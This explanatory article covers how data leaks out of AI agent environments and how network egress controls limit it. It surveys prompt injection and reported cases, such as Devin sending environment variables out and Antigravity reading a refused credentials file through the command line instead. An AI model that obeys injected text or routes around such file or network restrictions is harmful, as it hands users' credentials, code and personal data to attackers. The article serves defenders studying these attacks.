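# Data exfiltration from AI agent environments: what a callback can leak and how network controls limit it

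## Agents, their environments and how data leaves them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A chatbot without tools returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, the model's text can include a request to open a file, run a command, fetch a web page or send an email. A surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this cycle until the task ends. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists an agent's usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Designers intend agents to work without continuous human intervention, so much of the cycle runs with nobody watching.

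The agent environment is the machine, container or account in which the tools run, with everything they can read and reach. Its size varies a great deal, even among one company's products. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three arrangements. Code that the claude.ai chat service runs sits in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Cowork, a product for office work, has access to a folder that the user picks. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own machine and can reach the filesystem, the command line and the network, because a coding agent without that access is of limited use. That access also covers things the user was probably not thinking about when typing the request, such as unpublished source code, login keys and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that the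 operating system passes to running programs, and they often hold passwords for databases and cloud services.

A sandbox is an environment in which the system limits access to files and the network, regardless of what the model outputs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that both limits are necessary, because a compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Egress is traffic that leaves an environment. A common way to restrict it is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations. Under a default-deny rule, the system blocks traffic to any destination not on the list.

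### Why a model follows text it should only read

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when companies were first connecting chatbots to web search. The user is a victim in this attack, whereas most earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the user was the attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, defines the threat model as an honest user, a request that reaches the agent unmodified, and an attacker who controls only the contents of a document.

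The attack works because instructions and documents reach the model in the same form. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. A conventional model gives a token the same embedding whether it appears in an instruction or in a document (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025, *ASIDE*), so it has to learn in training to infer the token's role from context. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge a passage's role largely by how it sounds, even when a label gives its true source.

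Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which programmers fixed with queries that keep data separate from commands, so the database engine can never read the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models, which have no separate slot for data and only predict the next token from all the text so far.

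Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. They consider an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of representation. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.8, even this observer is wrong one time in ten. Raw embeddings are certain to overlap, since instructions and documents share words like "the" and "you". For deeper layers, where context has changed the representations, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without deriving it. Their argument is a good reason to distrust guarantees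 about models of this design, but they do not estimate how often a well-trained one will fail or consider controls outside the model, such as a separate program that authorises each tool call.

There is evidence that models represent the distinction between instructions and data, at least in part. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested two small open models on 1,440 prompts in which the same content, such as a simple sum, appeared either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. The experimenters varied the wording and quotation marks independently of that role. A simple classifier using the models' internal states ranked instructions above data with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only surface features such as format scored 0.508. However, the experiment did not include instructions disguised as data or data disguised as instructions,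 and a distinction in a model's internal states does not necessarily determine what the model does next.

Changes to the architecture can help a model separate instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues rotate the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed angle, which marks them as data from the first layer. Injections then succeed less often, but some still do. The method requires software to identify in advance which input is data. This is easy for an email program but harder for a coding agent whose user asks it to follow the installation steps in a downloaded document, because the agent is supposed to act on that outside text.

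### Three conditions for a leak

An agent can follow a hostile instruction without leaking anything. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025) quotes the US standards institute NIST, which defines exfiltration as the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". With agents, this is often done through a callback, a request from the agent's environment to a server that the attacker controls or can read. The attacker does not have to break in, because the connection starts inside the environment.

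Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gave the conditions for such a theft their best-known name, the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. People often install a tool because it can access their private data. Untrusted content can come in through any email, web page, bug report or image that a stranger can write or alter. Loading a picture from a web address, or showing the user a link to click, can send information out just as an email can. A single connector to a code-hosting site may meet all three conditions if it reads public comments, opens private projects and publishes changes.

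If any one condition is missing, the theft fails. UT Austin's lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* points out that the task often makes one of the three unavoidable. An agent that reviews a stranger's code must read untrusted content, so the defender has to remove its access to secrets or the network instead. Willison, in his *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, holds that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two older terms from security engineering, source and sink. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include deleting data as well as sending it, so these terms cover more kinds of harm than the trifecta, which is about theft.

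An agent with access to private data and a way to send it can also leak that data without an attacker. The Claw-like agent tests include 22 tasks in which the user makes an ordinary request, such as sending an email or uploading a file, and the material the agent attaches happens to contain a plaintext password. Even a model that resists every injection could leak data this way, but limiting what the agent can read would help.

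### The confused deputy

An attacker in these cases usually has no right to the data, but the agent does. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone without that authority gets it to act on their behalf.

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold shared computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing file. Users could name any file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

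Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user's request, and could not tell the two apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. To send output to the billing file, a user would then have had to give the compiler a token for that file, which the user would not have had.

An agent carries its user's authority in much the same way, and the words that direct it may come from anyone. The mix-up is also hard to spot afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate. Engineers could fix the compiler because each write had a definite origin that a better system could track, but the same repair does not work for agents. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies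 and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. On that view, the useful question is how much a confused agent could do.

### Two routes out

In the first route, the model itself puts the data into a tool call. It reads a file, which adds the contents to its context, and then writes some of them into a web request, an email or a public comment.

In the second, the agent runs code from outside, which can gather files and open connections by itself. The code may be a downloaded program, a software package or a project's own test suite. It runs with the user's permissions, or with those the sandbox allows. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes this for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. A bundled script can read environment variables, which leaves no trace of file access, and send them over the same network channels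 that the agent uses for legitimate work.

Data exfiltration and command execution need separate tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has one task in which the agent must download and run an untrusted program and others in which it must send a user's data to a stranger. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviews flaws that the researcher Johann Rehberger found in coding agents, and it also lists exfiltration and command execution as distinct patterns.

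The difference matters because it affects when the model can stop a leak. On the first route, the model can stop when it reads the hostile text, when it opens the file, or when it writes out the secret next to an unfamiliar address. Once a script is running, the model no longer controls what is sent and may never see the data. A user who approved the command saw the script's name, which need not mention any file or server. The attack may not need an injection, since an honest request to install a package is enough if the package is hostile.

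Anthropic warns that any external resource, such as a web page or package, carries both a code-execution risk and a prompt-injection risk, and that the usual audits of third-party software address only the first. A project with clean code will pass a code review even if its description contains instructions aimed at agents.

### From a request to a canary

An invented case shows where a defender can step in. A developer asks a coding agent to read the online manual of a charting library and write a short example. The project folder contains a settings file with a "password" in it. A security team has set this up as a test, so the password is a canary, a marker that unlocks nothing, and the team owns the outside server used in the test.

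Published experiments use similar precautions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) used mock tools that recorded what the agent tried to send and never opened a connection. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) ran a mock web server inside an isolated container and counted a leak when the server received a request containing the planted secret. Only the second design could show whether a network control had stopped an attempt, so the invented test also uses a server.

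1. The agent fetches the manual. One paragraph, planted by the testers, asks for the project's settings to go to an outside address. The model may ignore it, or warn the developer, who may also get a prompt to approve the next step. This is the first stopping point: **the judgement of the model and its user**.
2. The model goes along with the paragraph, and the agent opens the settings file. If the sandbox had kept that file out of reach, or the password had been stored elsewhere, the agent would have found nothing to send. The second stopping point is **the secret**.
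3. The agent issues a request to the test server. A control at the edge of the environment can compare the server's name with an allowlist and refuse the connection. The third is **the destination**.
4. The address turns out to be on the list. A control that inspects outgoing data could still recognise the canary in the request, and one that watches for patterns could notice if such requests kept recurring. The fourth is **the traffic**.

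The server then records the canary, and the test counts this as a leak. UT Austin notes that disclosure cannot be undone, so if the password had been real, restoring the project to an earlier state would not have reversed the leak.

If the library came with a set-up script that sent the data, the model's judgement could prevent this only before the script started. The other three controls would work as before, since the script runs inside the same environment and has to use the same way out. This is a large part of why Anthropic advises building limits into the environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. OpenAI gives the model more credit, reporting that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. A check on outgoing information is meant to catch the rest.

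## What a callback can carry

The canary in the invented test was one password in one settings file. A real callback can carry anything the agent's tools can read, which on a developer's own machine is nearly everything the developer can read. Most operating systems attach permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs. A coding agent and any script it starts run under the developer's account, so both can open the developer's files as freely as a text editor can. Environment variables are also exposed, because a program normally passes a copy of its own variables to every program it starts. Exceptions include the prompt that macOS displays before an application first opens certain personal folders, and a sandbox adds more restrictions.

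| Data | Where it usually sits | Why an ordinary process can read it | What an attacker learns | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host: machine name, network addresses | Operating system settings; the source address of every connection | Programs need it to communicate over a network | Whose network the code has reached | The attacker singles out the machine for further attack |
| User: account name, identity, employer | The login session; settings of programming tools; accounts open in a browser | Programs use it to find the user's folder and to label the user's work | Who is at the keyboard and for whom they work | Phishing, impersonation, harassment |
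| Platform: operating system, build or cloud service | Operating system; environment variables on build servers | Installers need it to choose the right files | What kind of machine it is and what will run there | A follow-up attack that suits the machine |
| Credentials: cloud keys, repository and package tokens, SSH keys | Environment variables; files in the home or project folder | Command-line tools log in without asking each time | Which services the user can reach, and how to log in to them | Stolen data, large bills, tampered software |
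| Source code | The project folder and other local copies | The agent's task depends on it | How a product works and where it is weak | Copying; a search for flaws |
| Context and memory | The current conversation; notes saved between sessions | The model receives it as input | The user's plans, work and private life | Exposure of personal or confidential matters |

### Host, user and platform

Even an empty request reveals to the server the network address that the connection came from, and public registers show whether that address belongs to a company, a home internet provider or a cloud service. A script can add the machine's name, which many companies build from an employee's name, an office or an asset number. It can also list the machine's internal network addresses, which hint at the layout of the company's internal network. Operating systems rarely restrict access to this information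 because ordinary programs use it all the time.

Account names often consist of a surname and an initial. Developers' machines usually also hold the developer's name and email address, because version-control tools, which keep the history of a project's code, read both from a settings file and write them into every change. The domain of a work email address reveals the employer. With a name, an employer and the title of a current project, an attacker can write a convincing phishing message to the person or a colleague. An agent that drives a web browser can find the same details in any account the user has open. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, in which Perplexity's Comet browser looked up the user's email address on an account page and sent it to an outside site.

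Platform details include the operating system, its version and the processor type. Build servers, which automatically compile and test a project's code after each change, usually also have environment variables that name the build service and the project. These details help an attacker pick follow-up code that will run on the machine, or look up known flaws in that version of the operating system.

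A callback with only host, user and platform data contains no secret, but it is useful to an attacker, mainly as proof that their code ran. Someone who plants a hostile package often has no other confirmation. Download counts are a poor substitute because mirrors and automated scanners download packages without running them.

The same details also show what sort of machine ran the code. A personal account name on a Mac, calling from a home internet address, suggests a developer's laptop with that developer's logins. A generic account at a cloud address, with a build service's variables present, suggests a build server, which may hold the keys for publishing software to customers. A freshly installed machine with default names may belong to a security researcher running the package to see what it does. Anyone counting victims has to sort callbacks the same way, because a callback from a researcher's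 test machine is not evidence that a company's agent ran the package.

A 2026 experiment shows how much a modest callback can establish. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and the Fortune 500, looking for files that websites publish to help language models find their documentation. They found 8,265 of these files, and 120, each on a different site, pointed to a software package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that made any machine running them contact the researchers' server.

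The first callback came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The callbacks also recorded the chain of parent processes (which program had started which). This chain showed the researchers that coding agents were involved, among them Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Without it, they would have known only that somebody had installed the package. The agents had not been given a hostile instruction; they were following the companies' own documentation, which happened to name something a stranger could claim.

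One callback shows that code ran once. If callbacks keep coming, the attacker also knows that the machine is still within reach.

### Credentials

Host and user details help an attacker plan, while a credential lets the attacker act with its owner's rights. A cloud key can open stored data or start rented machines at the owner's expense. A repository token gives access to private code and often allows changes to it. A package token lets its holder publish a new version of a library, which reaches everyone who installs the update. An SSH key is a file used to log in to remote machines. A passphrase can protect it, but many people don't set one so that scripts can use the key unattended.

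Developers' machines store credentials so that command-line tools don't have to ask for a password at every step, and agents running there can use them too. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The engineer was already signed in through the AWS command-line tool, so the agent used that sign-in. The story comes from an early deployment by HYPR, which sells a product in this area, but it is plausible because any program the engineer started could have done the same.

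One credential often gives an attacker access to others. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how an attacker could move from the keys and tokens on a developer's machine to the company's build pipelines and then to its cloud infrastructure. A build pipeline has to log in to many services, so a token that lets someone alter the pipeline may be more useful to an attacker than anything else on the laptop.

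Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, was the target of a clear early demonstration of credential theft. Its built-in secrets manager passed users' secrets to the agent's machine as environment variables, which kept them out of the code but let every process the agent started read them. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports tests Johann Rehberger ran in April 2025. He put hostile text in a GitHub bug report and asked Devin to investigate it.

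Rehberger got Devin's environment variables to an outside server through the command line, the agent's web browser and an image that loaded in the chat window. In the command-line test, Devin's first attempts failed with errors, and the agent corrected its request until it worked. In another test, it pasted tokens for the workplace services Jira and Slack into a third party's web page. Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, so nothing outside the model blocked these transfers.

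Cognition had apparently turned off Slack's link previews for Devin's posts, and that precaution did work. Slack can fetch a preview of any link in a message, which would have sent the data without a click. With previews off, the link leaked nothing until Rehberger clicked it himself.

Rehberger reported the flaws to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later questions about a fix, and he published more than 120 days after reporting. He recommended blocking internet access by default and refusing to load images or links from untrusted domains. His findings describe Devin as it was in April 2025 and are not evidence of how it handles secrets or network access today. When he published, he noted that Cognition might have added tools and integrations since his tests.

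The weakness extends beyond Devin, because environment variables work the same way wherever a program runs. A list of precautions on Willison's weblog (August 2026) advises against exposing home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials to the agent at all.

### Source code and other files

Source code is harder to keep from a coding agent than a password, because the agent needs the code to do its job. A stolen copy shows how a product works, including features the company has not announced. It also lets an attacker look for flaws without sending suspicious traffic to the running product. Code often contains the names of internal servers, and sometimes passwords that a developer typed in and forgot to remove. Even the address of a private repository can reveal that a project exists and what the company calls it.

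Code and credentials can leave in the same request. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming tool built around the Gemini model. As Willison recounts, a web page posing as an integration guide led the agent to collect the user's AWS keys and short excerpts of their code, then send both to an outside site through its browser. By default, Antigravity's file-reading tools refuse to open files that a project excludes from version control, which is where developers tend to keep such keys. After that refusal the agent read the file from the command line instead, so restricting one tool does little to protect a file that another tool under the same account can open.

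Agents for office work put other documents at risk. In January 2026, a hostile email caused Superhuman's AI mail assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's online form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and issued a fix. In May, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork made it possible to leak download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service. Those links work without a login, so anyone who receives one can download the whole file later from somewhere else. The size of the outgoing request therefore greatly understates how much data the leak exposes.

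### The agent's own context and memory

An agent also holds information that may exist nowhere else on the machine. Its context, the model's current input, includes the conversation, the files it has opened and the results of its tool calls. Many assistants also have a memory, which is a set of notes from earlier sessions. According to Cisco, coding agents keep notes about a user's preferences, a project's architecture and past decisions. If the agent saves its notes on the user's machine, a script can read them like any other file. If the provider keeps them on its own servers, they would usually leak through the model, which can write them into a request.

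Such a memory can reveal more about a user than most single files on their laptop. Willison (2026) reproduced a prompt that Anthropic offered in March for moving memories from another assistant to Claude. It asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored, including the user's name, location, job, family and interests, their projects and goals, the tools and programming languages they use, and corrections they have made to the assistant's behaviour.

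In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that private data could leak from Claude's ordinary chat service. Claude had memories of past conversations and a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had foreseen that a hostile page could get the model to write private data into a web address and visit it, so the tool accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The software enforced this fixed rule regardless of the model's output.

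However, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site where Claude's choice of links revealed information about the user to the server. Willison (2026) reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page in a normal browser would have seen nothing odd.

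Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping the tool from following links in the content it fetches. It did not pay Paul a bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally.

Paul's result shows that the leak was possible but doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds. It matters because the attack worked even though Claude was not working on the user's machine and no password or file was involved. The data came from Claude's memory, and a name, a city and an employer together are enough to identify most people. The fix also had a drawback, since following links from one page to the next is a normal way to research a subject.

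### Agentjacking: what Tenet collected

Tenet Security published the most widely reported study of callbacks from coding agents in June 2026. Press reports tend to conflate what Tenet collected with what an attacker could have taken. The attack, which Tenet called "agentjacking", begins with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Each project has a Data Source Name, or DSN, a public key that websites include in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can use the key to submit a report, but not to read existing ones.

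Tenet used such keys to submit false reports containing what looked like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's connector, followed the advice, and ran a package that Tenet had published. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools.

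Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a public Sentry DSN that would accept a false report. For an attack to succeed, the organisation would also need an agent connected to Sentry, with permission to run commands, and a developer who asked it to look at the errors. The number of organisations at real risk may therefore be much smaller.

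The second figure is the strongest evidence in the study because it rests on code that ran. Tenet's post describes more than 100 agents acting on the planted reports. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* says the organisations involved included a Fortune 500 company, a large hosting provider, scientific software firms, startups and individual developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines.

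The third figure is a success rate of 85%, across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The accounts disagree about what the 100 counts. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test against more than 100 organisations with 85% success, whereas Tenet's post reports more than 100 agents that did act. So 100 could be the number of attempts, of which about 85 succeeded, or the number of successes, from roughly 118 attempts. The rate is high either way, but it applies to agents that were reading a planted report, and is not the chance that a given company would fall victim.

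The callbacks contained less than the headlines suggest. According to HEAL Security, which gives the most specific account, the package checked environment variables for sensitive material, looked at the sizes of configuration files for AWS and Docker (a tool for running software in containers), and inspected the machine's network interfaces. It then sent a limited description to Tenet's server in a request labeled as a security scan. *Agentjacking* (2026) likewise describes the package reporting that credential files existed. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Tenet told the press it gathered such metadata and did not steal secrets.

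Tenet's post places a longer list of data "within an attacker's reach", including AWS keys, GitHub tokens, private repository addresses and the developer's identity. The same sentence describes the data as "silently exfiltrated", which could lead a reader to think that the keys themselves had been exfiltrated. Hackread is more careful and writes that the attack could expose such secrets if someone used it with a malicious package.

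The package could almost certainly have read these files on an ordinary machine, because it ran under the developer's own account and the files were the developer's own. The size of a file does not prove this by itself, since many systems reveal file sizes to programs that have no right to read the contents. The presence of a key also does not show that the key still works or gives access to anything valuable. The study therefore supports Tenet's claim that credentials were within reach, but the harm that would have followed remains an estimate.

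Tenet has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It specialises in the security of autonomous agents, according to Muncaster (2026) in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. It published its post on 9 June, shortly before its launch, which Riley (2026) covered on 17 June in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*. That interest is a reason to be wary of the post's broader claims, though not to doubt that the code ran. The post claims, in particular, that the attack is invisible to every security control and that the agent's runtime is the only place left to catch it. But Tenet's package had to contact Tenet's server, so a default-deny rule that left that server off its allowlist would have stopped this callback. In a sandbox without the developer's credentials, the package would have had less to report.

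Tenet also found that agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This finding matters to its dispute with Sentry over who should fix the problem. Tenet reported the problem on 3 June, and Sentry acknowledged it the same day. Sentry added a filter that blocks the specific text Tenet had used, but declined to change the underlying design, which it called "technically not defensible", and said model makers should act. *Agentjacking* noted that in June, Tenet's account was the only source for this response.

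Sentry has a fair point about its own end, since crash reports come from strangers' browsers, so the key has to be public and a false report can look exactly like a true one. Filtering for one piece of text is still a weak remedy, because a differently worded report would pass. VPNCentral suggests marking everything from Sentry as untrusted before an agent reads it. That seems sensible, but a label alone will not be enough if agents disregard plain warnings about untrusted data.

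In August Tenet extended the work under the name "ghostjacking". Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* mentions a trillion-dollar technology company, a global payments provider and a leading AI laboratory among the organisations with an exposed set-up of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure service. As with the 2,388 organisations, exposure makes an attack possible but doesn't show that one happened.

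### What the owner can undo

Leaked credentials are the easiest loss to repair, although they can cause the most damage in the first hour. The owner can revoke a token, and some temporary tokens expire on their own. An SSH key takes more effort because the owner has to revoke it on every machine that accepts it. Revocation doesn't undo what the attacker has already done, such as copying a database or publishing a tampered package, and it requires the owner to know which credentials leaked. Willison therefore recommends that any cloud key visible to a coding agent belong to a non-production account with a strict spending limit, so that an attacker can do little before the owner notices.

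Host and platform details come next. A company can rename or rebuild a machine and change its addresses, and a software update makes the old version number useless. Few companies would do this over a leaked machine name alone. But if a callback shows that unknown code ran, rebuilding the machine may be prudent because the code could have left something behind.

The owner of stolen source code cannot recall it or confirm that every copy is gone. They can fix the flaws in the code and replace any passwords it contained, and the stolen copy will slowly become outdated as the product changes. But any secret method or unannounced product it revealed cannot be made secret again.

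Leaks of personal information are the hardest to remedy. People can change their email address, and sometimes their employer or city, but they shouldn't have to because an assistant followed the wrong link. The fix in the Superhuman case could not make the medical and legal messages private again. A fast response helps most when credentials leak, but nearly all of the protection for code, correspondence and identity has to come before the request is sent.

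## The case for restricting destinations

A control at the edge of the environment can block a request without determining who prompted it or what it contains, because it checks only which server the request is for. If the environment can reach only approved hosts, an attacker who has taken over the agent cannot send data to any other server. This holds whether they persuaded the model, fooled the user or planted code in a package, and even if they encrypted the data so that no scanner would recognise it.

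In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher phished a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that read like routine task instructions. One step told Claude to send the colleague's AWS credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that its model-level defences depend on what the user intends, and here the user had supplied the instruction. It concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by blocking the request regardless of intent or by keeping the credentials file out of reach. All the runs used one prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general failure rate, but a network rule would have handled the request the same way in every run.

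Of those two remedies, only the network rule also protects source code, which a coding agent must be able to read. The rule also stops hostile code from fetching further instructions or giving an attacker remote control of the machine, since both need an outbound connection. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, lists egress limits as mandatory, but secret injection and a ban on reading files outside the project as only recommended.

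### How a request passes through the proxy

In the kind of secure deployment Anthropic describes, the sandbox is a container with no network connection of its own, so any attempt to look up a domain name or connect directly to another machine fails. The container's one opening is a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. The socket leads to an egress proxy, a relay that runs outside the container and has network access.

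To fetch a web page, a program sends the proxy a connection request with the host's name. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If the name matches, the proxy connects to the host and relays the encrypted traffic in both directions. Otherwise it refuses the connection and records the attempt.

Developers need to know when a request has been blocked, or they will see only a task that failed for no obvious reason. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes how this works in Managed Agents, a service that runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. If the proxy refuses a program's request, the program gets an error naming the blocked host. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change for people to review. When the agent's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the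 command that tried to reach it.

The rule has to cover every program in the sandbox, including scripts whose behaviour is not visible to the model. NVIDIA's team argues that checks within the agent software cannot do this. Such a check can examine a command before it starts, but not what the resulting process does. The operating system handles every connection the process opens, so a rule at that level still applies.

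### Keeping the proxy out of the agent's hands

Programs usually read a proxy's address from an environment variable, but a program can ignore that variable and try to connect directly. The proxy therefore has to be the only route that works. The agent must also be unable to edit the list of allowed destinations or switch off the rule that forces traffic through the proxy, since an attacker could inject instructions to do either.

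INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes how one developer at the software consultancy did this on a Mac. The agents ran in a virtual machine, the proxy ran on the Mac itself, and firewall rules in the virtual machine dropped almost all traffic not addressed to the proxy. The developer then disabled the proxy settings and confirmed that direct connections failed.

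The set-up was good, but the rules disappeared whenever the virtual machine restarted. The developer wrote a small service to reload them and added a flashing warning to the command prompt that would appear if the service failed. Without the warning, the agents could have had open access and nobody would have noticed. The rules also sit inside the virtual machine, so they hold only while the agent lacks administrator rights there.

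A hosting company can enforce network restrictions outside the agent's container. Pluto Security found that changing the proxy settings inside a container in Anthropic's Managed Agents did not bypass the controls, because the container could not look up domain names directly and a separate firewall blocked direct connections. It also found that Anthropic adds six hosts to whatever list the customer sets, including one at Sentry, the error-reporting service, so the customer's own settings don't show everywhere an agent can connect.

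### Name lookups and internal addresses

Before connecting to a host, a computer asks the Domain Name System (DNS) for its numerical address. If the nearest DNS server does not know the answer, it passes the question on, and the question can reach a server run by the domain's owner. The lookup can therefore carry a small message to that owner even if no connection follows. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but allows lookups of any domain can still leak data this way.

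NVIDIA's team recommends restricting DNS lookups to designated trusted servers. The container without a network is stricter, because programs inside it cannot look up any names, and the proxy can check a name against the list before resolving it. INNOQ's developer initially left lookups open and listed closing them as a next step.

A permitted domain can also lead to the wrong address, because whoever controls the domain chooses where it points. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, in the Codex manual, Codex's network proxy, when turned on, looks up each domain and blocks the request if the lookup fails or the address is not public. OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk without eliminating it, since the domain can point to a different address by the time the connection is made. It advises users who expect hostile DNS to enforce limits at a lower level of the network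 as well.

On a cloud machine, the most important non-public address to block is the metadata service's. Programs use this service to get information about the machine they are running on. Cloud providers run it at a link-local address, which works only from the machine or its immediate network. The reply can include temporary credentials for the cloud account, so a request could give an agent credentials that nobody meant it to have, even though the request does not go to an outside server.

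Codex's proxy blocks link-local addresses by default. It also blocks private addresses, which lead to other machines on an internal network, and the addresses a machine uses to reach itself. Developers often need the last kind to test a website on their own computer. The settings that OpenAI (2026) published for its own staff turn this protection off so that Codex can run such tests. The manual also describes exceptions for a single local address, which seem the better choice where one address is enough.

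### Exact hosts, programs and paths

An entry on the list can name one host or use a wildcard to cover every subdomain of a domain. The difference matters for storage services, where each customer's storage area can have its own subdomain. Cursor's *Security & Network*, the manual for its cloud agents, says that uploading screenshots requires access to one Amazon storage host and warns against using a wildcard, which would open every storage area in that Amazon region. The default list in Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, which covers Claude Code's cloud version, has a wildcard for all of `amazonaws.com`, where an attacker can also rent storage.

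The same allowlist entry can mean different things in different products. On GitHub, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. In Codex and Managed Agents, it matches only that exact host, and a wildcard such as `*.example.com` covers the subdomains but not `example.com`. Someone who copied a list from Codex to GitHub would permit subdomains they didn't intend to.

A rule can also depend on which program or tool makes the request. A firewall on the same machine might let a package installer reach a registry, the public server that distributes packages, and block other programs from reaching it. This protection is limited because installers often run scripts that come with the packages. Claude Code has separate rules for shell commands and for its built-in web-fetching tool, so restricting one does not restrict the other.

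Some controls are finer still and limit the type of request. Web requests have a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for sending data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits Codex's cloud agent to GET and two related methods. This setting blocks ordinary uploads, but the address in a GET request can still carry data. GitHub's list also accepts paths, so an organisation can allow one project's folder on a package server without allowing the rest of the server.

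Encryption makes these limits harder to enforce, because a proxy that only relays encrypted traffic can see the host but not the method or path. To apply a rule to either, the proxy has to accept the program's encrypted connection itself, read the request and open a second encrypted connection to the destination. Programs normally treat this as an attack, so the operator must install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox to make them trust the proxy. INNOQ's developer considered this approach but rejected it, partly because of the work of changing every store of trusted certificates.

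Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic either. It relies on the host name that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the list. Anthropic suggests a decrypting proxy for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee. The claim that disguise does not help an attacker therefore holds for the data, but may not hold for the destination if the proxy cannot check it.

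### A sample policy

Suppose a company uses an agent to update and test its online shop, with a proxy that decrypts traffic. The policy has four rules:

- On the package server, `packages.example.com`, allow GET requests only.
- On the code host, `git.example.com`, allow GET and POST requests, but only for the shop's own project.
- Refuse private and link-local addresses, except those of these two servers.
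- Refuse and log everything else.

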